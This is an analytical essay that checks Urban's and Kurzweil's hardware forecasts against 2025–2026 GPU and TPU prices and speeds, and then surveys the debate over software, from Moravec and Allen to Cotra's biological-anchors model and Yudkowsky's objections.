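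The bottom row assumes that $100 million buys exactly 100,000 times as much computing power as $1,000. This might overestimate what the money buys, because large machines also need fast connections between their processors. One of Bostrom's examples suggests that the assumption is roughly right. IBM agreed to supply an $85 million supercomputer in 2000 that would perform 10^13 operations per second. Urban's series implies 2.7 × 10^13 for that money, which is too high by a factor of nearly three, or about a year and a half of growth.

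A smaller budget makes the date later. Kurzweil expected one cent to buy a brain's worth of computing power around 2037, 14 years after $1,000 would.

The effect is much larger when growth is slow. AI Impacts' interval of −14 to 41 years assumes a budget of $2.6 million. With a budget of $1,000 and the same growth of 16 percent a year, both ends move 53 years later, to roughly 2056 and 2111, a shift almost as large as the width of the original interval.

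## What $1,000 bought in 2025 and 2026

For Urban's forecast to come true, $1,000 had to buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2025. In January of that year, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, its fastest consumer graphics card, at $1,999, so half of the card's speed is a fair measure of what $1,000 bought.

### The RTX 5090 at different precisions

By Nvidia's specification, the card has 21,760 general-purpose arithmetic units and a top clock speed of 2.407 billion ticks a second. Each unit can do a multiplication and an addition in one tick:

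- 21,760 × 2 × 2.407 × 10^9 = 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second, with 32-bit numbers
- 1.05 × 10^14 ÷ 1.999 = 5.2 × 10^13 for $1,000

The card also has tensor cores, which work faster on numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia's headline rating of 3,352 trillion operations a second is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparse data, in which two of every four numbers are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero but the rating includes them, so the speed with ordinary data is half the rating.

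| Precision | Trillions of operations per second | For $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 | 8 × 10^11 |
| 32-bit | 105 | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| 8-bit | 838 | 4.2 × 10^14 |
| 8-bit, sparse data | 1,676 | 8.4 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit | 1,676 | 8.4 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit, sparse data | 3,352 | 1.7 × 10^15 |

The same card's ratings therefore differ by a factor of 2,000. Low-precision ratings may suit a comparison with the brain, since a synapse stores only about 4.7 bits of information by one measurement. They are less suited to a comparison with older computers, which were rated on longer numbers. Multiplying operations by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does, gives the card the same score for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic on ordinary data.

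These figures also leave out the cost of the rest of the computer. If the other parts cost another $1,000, the 8-bit figure falls from 4.2 × 10^14 to 2.8 × 10^14.

Cheaper cards can be better value. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* lists AMD's RX 7600 at 21.5 trillion operations a second for $270, or 8 × 10^13 for $1,000, about 50 percent more than the RTX 5090 provides at 32 bits. The post labels this speed 8-bit, but it matches the card's 32-bit rating. The post's figures for Nvidia's H100 are for sparse data. With ordinary data, the H100 provides about 6.5 × 10^13 8-bit operations a second for $1,000, half the figure in the post.

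### Kurzweil's rented Google chip

Kurzweil's own chart shows a higher figure for 2023 than the H100's. In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, he described its latest point as a Google computer that performed 130 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. Screvi's page of extracts from his book of the same year, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes it as saying that $1,000 bought "up to 130 trillion computations per second" in 2023.

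The computer was a TPU v5e, a Google chip for AI, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*. It can perform 393 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Customers can only rent it, so the result depends on how many hours of rent count as the purchase price. Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* gives a list price of $1.20 an hour for each chip. If Kurzweil used the 8-bit speed, the calculation runs:

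- 393 trillion ÷ 130 billion = about $3,020 for the chip
- $3,020 ÷ $1.20 = about 2,520 hours, or 105 days of continuous use

This is a short life for a computer. Renting the chip day and night for three years costs about $31,500, which lowers the result to 1.2 × 10^13 for $1,000, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. But rent also pays for electricity, buildings, staff and Google's profit, so three years' rent overstates the cost of the hardware. The LessWrong post's estimate of $4,730 falls between the two and gives 8.3 × 10^13.

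The choice matters if the brain performs 10^14 calculations per second, because $1,000 then buys human-level computing power only if the chip's price is less than the cost of renting it for about 3,300 hours. Kurzweil's data point meets this condition, but the LessWrong estimate narrowly misses it.

Kurzweil has since switched to a newer Nvidia chip, which he said performed half a trillion calculations a second, according to The Singju Post's transcript of a talk. In March 2025, according to LifeArchitect's page of his talks, *Ray Kurzweil*, he described a 75-quadrillion-fold gain in computing per dollar since 1939. His chart starts at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, and multiplying by 75 quadrillion gives about 525 billion. The half-trillion figure is therefore also per dollar, and $1,000 buys about 5 × 10^14 calculations per second. Kurzweil did not give the chip's model or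 precision in the March talk, so lower-precision numbers may account for some of the fourfold gain over the Google chip.

### When the milestone counts as met

The table compares these results with three brain estimates: Moravec's 10^14, the 10^15 that is more likely than not to be enough according to Open Philanthropy's review, and the 10^16 that Urban used. "Met" shows how many brains' worth of computing $1,000 bought, and "missed" shows the factor by which it fell short.

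| Hardware and precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Brain at 10^14 | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | Missed, 1.9 | Missed, 19 | Missed, 190 |
| Google TPU, 2023, Kurzweil's price | 1.3 × 10^14 | Met, 1.3 | Missed, 7.7 | Missed, 77 |
| RTX 5090, 8-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 | Met, 4.2 | Missed, 2.4 | Missed, 24 |
| Nvidia chip in Kurzweil's talks | 5 × 10^14 | Met, 5 | Missed, 2 | Missed, 20 |
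| RTX 5090, 4-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | Met, 8.4 | Missed, 1.2 | Missed, 12 |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit, sparse data | 1.7 × 10^15 | Met, 17 | Met, 1.7 | Missed, 6 |

Hardware did not reach the 2025 milestone as Urban defined it. By the most generous count, $1,000 buys a sixth of human level (10^16), and a whole RTX 5090 reaches only a third of it. By a 32-bit count, $1,000 buys about half a percent of human level, which is closer to Urban's figure for 2015 than to his forecast for 2025.

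If computing per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the recent rate Epoch AI gives for AI chips, a sixfold shortfall would take four and a half years to close and a 190-fold shortfall about 13. Counting from 2025, $1,000 of hardware would reach 10^16 between about 2029 and 2038.

With a brain estimate of 10^14 calculations per second, $1,000 buys at least one brain's worth of computing in almost every row of the table. Kurzweil's 2005 estimates ranged from 10^14 to 10^15 before he added a safety margin. With an RTX 5090 running 8-bit arithmetic, $1,000 buys four brains' worth at the low end of that range but less than half of one at the high end.

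### Kurzweil's lower brain estimate

Kurzweil's 2024 book uses the lower figure. In the passage that Screvi quotes, he recalls estimating the brain's computation "at the level of neurons" to be on the order of 10^14 per second. *Will our children become cyborgs?*, a review of the book, also notes the drop from 10^16 in 2005. With the lower estimate, the Google chip is at 130 percent of human level instead of 1.3 percent.

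Kurzweil had used this number before. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a list of points from the book, includes his account of a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In the debate, Kurzweil argued that about 10^14 calculations per second were needed "to begin to emulate human intelligence", a weaker standard than matching everything a brain does. According to the review, he also acknowledged that 10^14 might not be enough, but expected that computers could simulate the protein activity in every neuron soon afterwards.

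The lower estimate, 10^14, has good scientific support. Two of the three calculations in his 2005 book gave that figure before he added his safety margin, and his synapse count comes close to it with a realistic firing rate and one operation per spike. Someone who had never heard of the 2025 milestone could reasonably choose 10^14 on this evidence.

But he also revised the estimate when the old one would have made his forecast fail. His 2005 formula predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, and his own data point for that year is about 80 times lower than the formula's value. Dividing the brain estimate by 100 removes a gap of roughly that size. The forecast had looked cautious because the old estimate left a margin, and it no longer does if that margin is removed when the forecast comes due.

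A fair test uses the same brain estimate for the forecast and the result. With an estimate of 10^14, Kurzweil's 2005 formula puts human-level hardware for $1,000 in 2016, and Urban's series puts it in 2018. On Kurzweil's chart, $1,000 hardware reached that level in about 2022 or 2023, so the formula was about six years too early. The lower figure may correct the brain estimate, but it doesn't make the hardware forecast accurate.

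Kurzweil has also changed how he describes the trend. In 2005 he fitted a curve whose growth rate kept rising, but in the Bessemer interview he called the trend "an absolute straight line" on a logarithmic chart, which means a constant growth rate. A constant rate lacks the acceleration he relied on in 2005 to claim that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter.

### How far growth fell short

Comparing growth rates avoids the dispute about the brain. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when his 2005 book came out. Doubling every year for 18 years would have multiplied the amount by 262,144, about 23 times as much.

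Dividing the Google chip's 1.3 × 10^14 by 11,200 gives 1.2 × 10^10 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005. This nearly matches Urban's figure for that year, but it is for the best machine available. Ordinary personal computers provided about a tenth as much computing power per dollar. Urban's series reaches 2.5 × 10^15 by 2023, which is 19 times what the Google chip provided. So on Kurzweil's data, almost all of the gap developed after 2005.

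An increase of 11,200-fold in 18 years means doubling every 16 months, the rate Kurzweil gives in the book. At that pace, prices fall about 41 percent a year. In his March 2025 talk, he still put the annual fall in the price of information technology at 50 percent, equivalent to yearly doubling. Over 18 years, the difference between these rates produces the 23-fold gap. It also affects his later forecasts. AI Impacts quotes a forecast from his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. Starting from the Google chip and doubling every 16 months gives 1.4 × 10^16 in 2032, about a seventh as much.

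### The end of rising clock speeds

Until about 2005, chips improved in two ways at once: each generation had more transistors, and they switched faster. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is the amount of charge it stores for each volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls to 0.7. If they also cut the voltage to 0.7, they can raise the clock speed 1.4 times:

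- Each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 = 0.48 times as much power.
- Twice as many transistors use 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 times as much, so the chip gets no hotter.

This stopped working when voltages became so low that transistors leaked current even when they were off. With the voltage fixed, the same step multiplies the heat from the same area by 2 × 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.96. Engineers kept adding transistors but largely stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion ticks a second, above the RTX 5090's 2.4 billion.

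If transistor counts double every two years, they rise 512-fold in 18 years. If clock speeds had also risen 1.4-fold every two years, computing power would have grown by a further factor of about 21. That factor is close to the gap between Kurzweil's data and yearly doubling, but the match is partly luck, because this rough calculation ignores gains from specialised designs and lower-precision numbers.

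CEO Interviews, summarising a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives a 5,000-fold rise in the performance of graphics chips over 12 years, with only a threefold gain from better manufacturing. The total rise is equivalent to doubling slightly faster than once a year. But it measures performance per chip, and AI chips also became much more expensive, so it doesn't show that $1,000 bought 5,000 times as much. Designers also can't repeat all of the gain. Part of it came from shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4, which halves their length three times, and only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit.

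### More expensive generations of chips

Shrinking transistors no longer makes each calculation much cheaper by itself. Every new manufacturing process needs more expensive machines and more steps, so a silicon wafer costs more, though it also holds more transistors. For example, if a process fits 1.6 times as many transistors on a wafer that costs 1.5 times as much, the cost per transistor falls by only 6 percent.

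Nvidia's last two top consumer cards show what happens when a new generation brings no major change in the manufacturing process.

| | RTX 4090, October 2022 | RTX 5090, January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $1,599 | $1,999 | +25% |
| Transistors | 76 billion | 92 billion | +21% |
| Power | 450 watts | 575 watts | +28% |
| 32-bit operations per second | 8.3 × 10^13 | 1.05 × 10^14 | +27% |
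| 32-bit operations per second for $1,000 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.2 × 10^13 | +1.5% |
| Data moved to and from memory per second | 1.0 terabytes | 1.8 terabytes | +78% |

Nvidia made the newer card faster mainly by using a bigger chip that draws more power, and charged more for it. After more than two years, a dollar bought almost no extra 32-bit computing, whereas yearly doubling would have given nearly five times as much. The newer card adds 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, while the older one could do 4-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers. Launch prices include Nvidia's profit, so they don't show how much of the price rise came from manufacturing costs.

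### Memory that can't keep up

A chip reaches its peak rating only if data arrives at its arithmetic units in time. The RTX 5090 can perform 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can fetch only 1.8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it must perform about 470 operations per byte fetched to reach that peak.

Some programs fall far short of that. When a language model answers a single user, the chip reads nearly all the model's stored numbers for each new word and uses each one for about one multiplication and one addition. At two operations per byte, the card performs 3.6 trillion operations a second, or 0.4 percent of its peak. That is 1.8 × 10^12 operations a second for $1,000, less than 2 percent of the lowest brain estimate in the table. Serving many users at once raises the figure, because the chip can use the same numbers for all of them before fetching more.

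The RTX 5090 narrowed this gap because its memory speed rose more than its arithmetic speed. Over longer periods, arithmetic speed has grown faster, as the comparison between Japan's Earth Simulator and El Capitan showed. Memory therefore explains little of the shortfall in peak operations per dollar, but it explains why useful computing can fall even further short. Memory also takes up space and money that could go into arithmetic. On Google's second-generation TPU, memory occupied 44 percent of the silicon and arithmetic 39 percent.

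Memory capacity is an even tighter limit. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or 16 for each $1,000. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, a brain-scale machine needs 100,000 gigabytes, which would take 3,125 cards costing $6.2 million at the launch price. In 2025, $1,000 therefore bought about a six-thousandth of the memory needed.

### Prices in 2026

A card's speed doesn't change after its launch, so a higher price reduces what $1,000 buys. The RTX 5090 provides 2.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations a second per $1,000 when it sells for $3,000, and 2.1 × 10^14 when it sells for $4,000. A 50 percent price rise would cancel about a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate.

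A memory shortage was the main pressure on prices going into 2026. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron announced that it would stop selling its Crucial products to consumers because AI data centres needed so much of its supply. The shortage makes a card with 32 gigabytes of memory more expensive to build, so $1,000 probably bought a smaller share of the same card in late 2026 than a year earlier, though the announcement doesn't show how much smaller. Epoch AI's growth rate doesn't show what households could buy in 2026, because it is based on sales of data-centre chips up to the end of 2025.

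Only a very large price change would affect whether the RTX 5090 meets the milestone. With 8-bit arithmetic and ordinary data, the card meets a brain estimate of 10^14 at any price up to about $8,400, but it would have to cost $84 or less to meet an estimate of 10^16.

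## Why equal computing power does not mean equal ability

Even if $1,000 bought 10^16 calculations per second, and the brain ran at that speed, the computer would still need a program that could do what a brain does. Forecasts based on hardware depend on the assumption that somebody will write such a program before the hardware arrives or soon afterwards.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The best historical evidence for this assumption comes from Moravec. In the 1990s many AI researchers expected human-level AI to take centuries, because progress over the previous fifty years had been slow. Moravec answered that for thirty of those years they had been using machines of about the same speed. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS to work with, because research groups kept moving to cheaper machines. They used the largest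 computers available in the 1950s, ageing mainframes by the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s individual $10,000 workstations that were hardly any faster.

Once 1 MIPS cost only $1,000, researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to each program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. At about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Extra computing power had partly replaced the programmer's insight, and this is the most important link between faster hardware and greater ability.

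Computer companies kept lending chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, while the rest of AI went without. Chess programs played atrociously in 1958, but by 1997 one had beaten the world champion. Moravec credited this improvement to a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

Computer chess is about as close to a controlled experiment as the history of AI offers, but chess has simple rules and suits brute-force search unusually well. In other fields, other things improved along with the hardware. For example, Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

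One of Moravec's own examples shows how much the method matters. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer:

- 5 weeks = about 3 million seconds
- 50 million instructions a second × 3 million seconds = 1.5 × 10^14 instructions

EQP used a method that suited the problem, so it needed very little computing power to do something no person had managed. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain does the same amount of computing in a second and a half.

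Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone was not enough. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, about a decade after $1,000 computers would match the brain's computing power. He thought much of the software would come from studying the brain, and that this research would speed up as scanners and computers improved.

### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged this timetable in MIT Technology Review. They argued, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, that the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these approaches to succeed by 2045.

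In "The Singularity Isn't Near", Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued mainly that scientific understanding doesn't improve on a schedule as chips do. The more closely scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to explain it, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". Neuroscientists can't plan to understand memory twice as well in two years, the way a chip company can plan to make its next product twice as fast. Faster computers help them analyse data, but they still have to develop a theory that explains it.

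In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He also argued that software improves much faster than Allen assumed. In one study, a standard production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about one minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

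Kurzweil argued against the complexity brake, saying that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks because it has to fit in the genome. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, far too little to specify 10^14 connections individually. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns, with learning supplying the details. Moravec had made a similar argument in 1998, comparing the brain's 100 billion neurons with the genome's few billion bits.

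The planning example shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips when researchers have a well-defined problem and a clear measure of success, but nobody had either for general intelligence. The genome argument limits how long the brain's design can be, but a short design can still be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can be hard to guess.

AI developers have since built systems from scratch by training large artificial neural networks on text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain or of human thought. Training let them use enormous amounts of computing power in place of much of that missing understanding. Allen and Greaves were right that faster chips would not quickly produce such a theory, as the continuing disagreement over the brain's computing power shows, but they were wrong to think software had to wait for it. Kurzweil was right that the software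 would advance quickly, although little of it came from reverse-engineering the brain.

### Training a system and running it

Urban's milestones measure the operations per second needed to run a program as fast as a brain. Training instead requires a total number of operations, which a slower machine can complete by running longer. In 1998, Moravec expected factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside robots, to do the learning and then copy the results into each robot.

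A person's brain does its learning while it runs, so a rough human equivalent of training compute is the total number of operations it performs while growing up. With the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith judged more likely than not to be enough:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

The table compares this total with the training compute of several AI models. The GPT-3 figure comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), and the others are estimates by Epoch AI. Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

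| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Human lifetimes at 10^16 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10^23 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 15 |
| Grok-3, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | 46 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 50 |

Some of these numbers are rough. When a developer reveals too little about a model, Epoch AI may estimate the figure from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

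Public estimates for 2026 are even less reliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable figures for recent models. One estimate, in the discussion of the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, puts Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10^27 FLOP, or a thousand lifetimes of brain computation.

GPT-4 trained on about twenty times as many operations as a person's brain performs in 32 years, and it still couldn't do everything an adult can. This may be because people start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a network starts from random numbers, or because the brain learns more from each operation. The brain estimate could also be too low. At Dettmers's 10^21 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 10^30 FLOP in 32 years, 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training used. The comparison can't show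 which explanation is right.

A $1,000 computer would help little with training. Even if Urban's machine had arrived on time with 10^16 operations per second, it would have needed about 1,600 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so at a third of its peak speed the data centre could do the same work in about 12 days. It could perform a human lifetime's 10^24 operations in about half an hour.

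Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while computing per dollar on AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The remaining factor of about 3.4 a year (5 divided by 1.49) comes from larger budgets and longer training runs. Computing per dollar, the quantity in Urban's series, therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

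### Cotra's forecast of training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used brain estimates to forecast how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main method had four steps:

1. Estimate how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain.
2. Estimate how many examples a network of that size needs to learn from.
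3. Multiply to get the total training compute.
4. Calculate when somebody could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

The computation needed to train a network depends heavily on how long each example lasts. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait months for it. Suppose a network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^13 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If each lasts an hour, it takes 3.6 × 10^31, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10^35. All of these are far above the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, a level that AI developers passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

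In her report, Cotra gave weights to several answers, including one based on all the computation in every animal brain throughout evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Alexander (2022) in *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra's approach improved on Urban's and Kurzweil's by counting the cost of creating an intelligent program as well as running it, replacing the $1,000 budget with what a large AI project might spend, and giving probabilities instead of a single year. But she still needed a number that links the brain to a machine.

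She estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that the estimate came partly from comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

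### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this kind of forecast could not work however carefully somebody did it. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, presented his case as a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that the date of AGI depends on three things:

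- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building intelligent programs
- how much computing power such a program needs, given that knowledge

Forecasters can plot how much computing power is available, but not how much AGI would need. The amount needed falls as knowledge grows, so at some point it must drop below the amount available. Nobody knows how quickly it is falling or where it started, and measuring the brain doesn't help, because the brain evolved through a process very different from engineering.

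Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computing power to electrical power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. The chip can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a thousand steps that each depend on the one before. Some tasks that take the brain a vast number of operations may therefore take a chip very few.

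The comparison with electricity goes too far, because a computer's power consumption is almost no guide to which programs it can run, while its speed does limit them, as Moravec found in his work on computer vision. More computing power also lets developers use methods that need less insight, as they did with programs that read text. The estimate of the brain's computing power is weak evidence about how much computing AGI needs, but it is better evidence than the brain's power consumption of 20 watts.

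Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is stronger, and the history of supercomputers supports it. In his 1988 book, Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and, as Yudkowsky recounts, expected strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. IBM's Blue Gene/L was already more than 25 times as fast as that in 2005, but nobody knew what software would give it human-level ability, and no human-level AI had appeared by 2010.

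Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a task every two or three years. If that were true, researchers using only methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computing power. With methods from 2006, they could have matched the Go program AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much. He found this implausible because AlphaGo used deep neural networks, which researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train.

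### How the forecast and the objection look now

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks much too late. She had moved it to 2040 by 2022. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already seemed much too conservative.

Alexander traces most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. He cites a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which compared Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Both models projected that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate, but algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year rather than the predicted 30 percent.

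Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the best method of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, a 2012 system, to reach the same accuracy. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks, which still have plenty of room for improvement, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

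The formula for turning a gap into a date shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020:

- 12 ÷ log 3.6 = 21.6 years, or about 2042
- 12 ÷ log 10.7 = 11.7 years, or about 2032

These rough dates are close to the published ones. Davidson's model gave 2043, and with the corrected growth rate it gives 2030. The brain estimate matters much less than the growth rate. Changing the estimate tenfold moves the date by about a year at the faster rate, while correcting the growth rate moves it by a decade.

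Alexander concludes that Cotra was right to expect smooth, measurable progress driven by computing power, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But he credits Yudkowsky for predicting that AGI would come before 2050, either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra expected or because somebody found better ones.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes this verdict, arguing that a major change did occur when developers began letting models do much more calculation while answering a question (test-time compute). This improved models without a matching increase in training compute, the quantity Cotra had forecast. One commenter replied that test-time compute saved only about two years, because it soon costs more than hiring a person.

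In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a participant in a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute lists the dates by which eight people guessed there was an even chance of AGI. The median was 2034, eighteen years earlier than the date in Cotra's report and much closer to current forecasts. Eight people are too few to show that intuition works better than modelling, and nobody can score any of these forecasts until AGI arrives.

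Later forecasters have kept Cotra's method of extrapolating effective compute but dropped the comparison with the brain. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the effective compute needed to reach that point from the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. Because the model uses AI performance rather than neurons and synapses, it avoids Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons, but it still assumes that progress on measured tasks will carry over to real work.

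### What a tenfold increase buys

Even with good software, a machine with ten times the computing power is seldom ten times as capable. Often each tenfold increase brings a similar gain:

ability = a + b × log(computing power)

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the gain in ability from each tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.7 a year, and ability rises by 0.7 × *b*. Geometric growth in computing power therefore produces linear growth in ability.

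Chess shows why this can happen. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, but a good program can skip so many bad lines that looking one move further ahead by either side multiplies its work by only about six. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine 3.6 × 10^10 in three minutes, a typical time for a tournament move:

log(3.6 × 10^10) ÷ log 6 = 13.6 moves ahead

This is close to the average of fourteen moves that Moravec gives, counting each side's moves separately. A machine ten times as fast would search only 1.3 moves further ahead. The ten-million-fold increase since the 1950s in the number of sequences examined added about nine moves.

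Language models show a similar pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year. That is about 20 points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

But training compute can't explain the whole gain. Models without extended reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The faster rate began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which rely on test-time compute, so their arrival looks more important than Alexander allows. The numbers also depend on how the index is constructed, because a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. Scoring the same tests differently could turn the straight line into a curve.

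Individual models can fall well off the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but did not seem much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* found that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4's training took several times as much computing as GPT-5's. But OpenAI probably used more computing on GPT-5 overall, because it ran many experiments before the final run.

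Urban's series covers twelve tenfold increases in computing power between 1985 and 2025. Under the logarithmic rule, each increase would bring the same gain in ability, so the $1,000 computer of 2015 would already have made nine of the twelve gains with only a thousandth of human-level computing power. The rule also makes parity at 10^16 operations per second less important, because moving from half a brain's computing power to a whole brain's brings the same small gain as any other doubling.

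Steady gains can still have sudden effects. A chess program that improves by the same amount each year loses to the world champion every year until it is good enough to win. A model that gets steadily better at mathematics may make no progress on a famous problem for years and then solve it.

### Theorem-proving models in 2026

By late 2026, AI models were proving major theorems that mathematicians had long failed to settle. These models ran in data centres, while $1,000 of hardware still provided at most a sixth of the computing power in Urban's brain-scale milestone. So these results came before the affordable brain-scale computer that was supposed to make them possible.

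These results support the general idea behind hardware forecasts. Developers achieved them largely by increasing computing power, using the kind of learning that Moravec saw emerging as machines passed 100 MIPS. A prediction that AI would stall until scientists understood human thought would have been badly wrong. Kurzweil's expectation that software would follow hardware within a decade or so was closer to what happened.

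The timing is weaker evidence for Urban's series. The series gave 2025, within about a year of the proofs, but the match depends on which hardware counts. Japan's K supercomputer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011, about fifteen years before the proofs. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, $1,000 of hardware will pass that speed between about 2029 and 2038. A forecaster who can choose the budget after the event can make almost any date from 2011 to 2038 look right.

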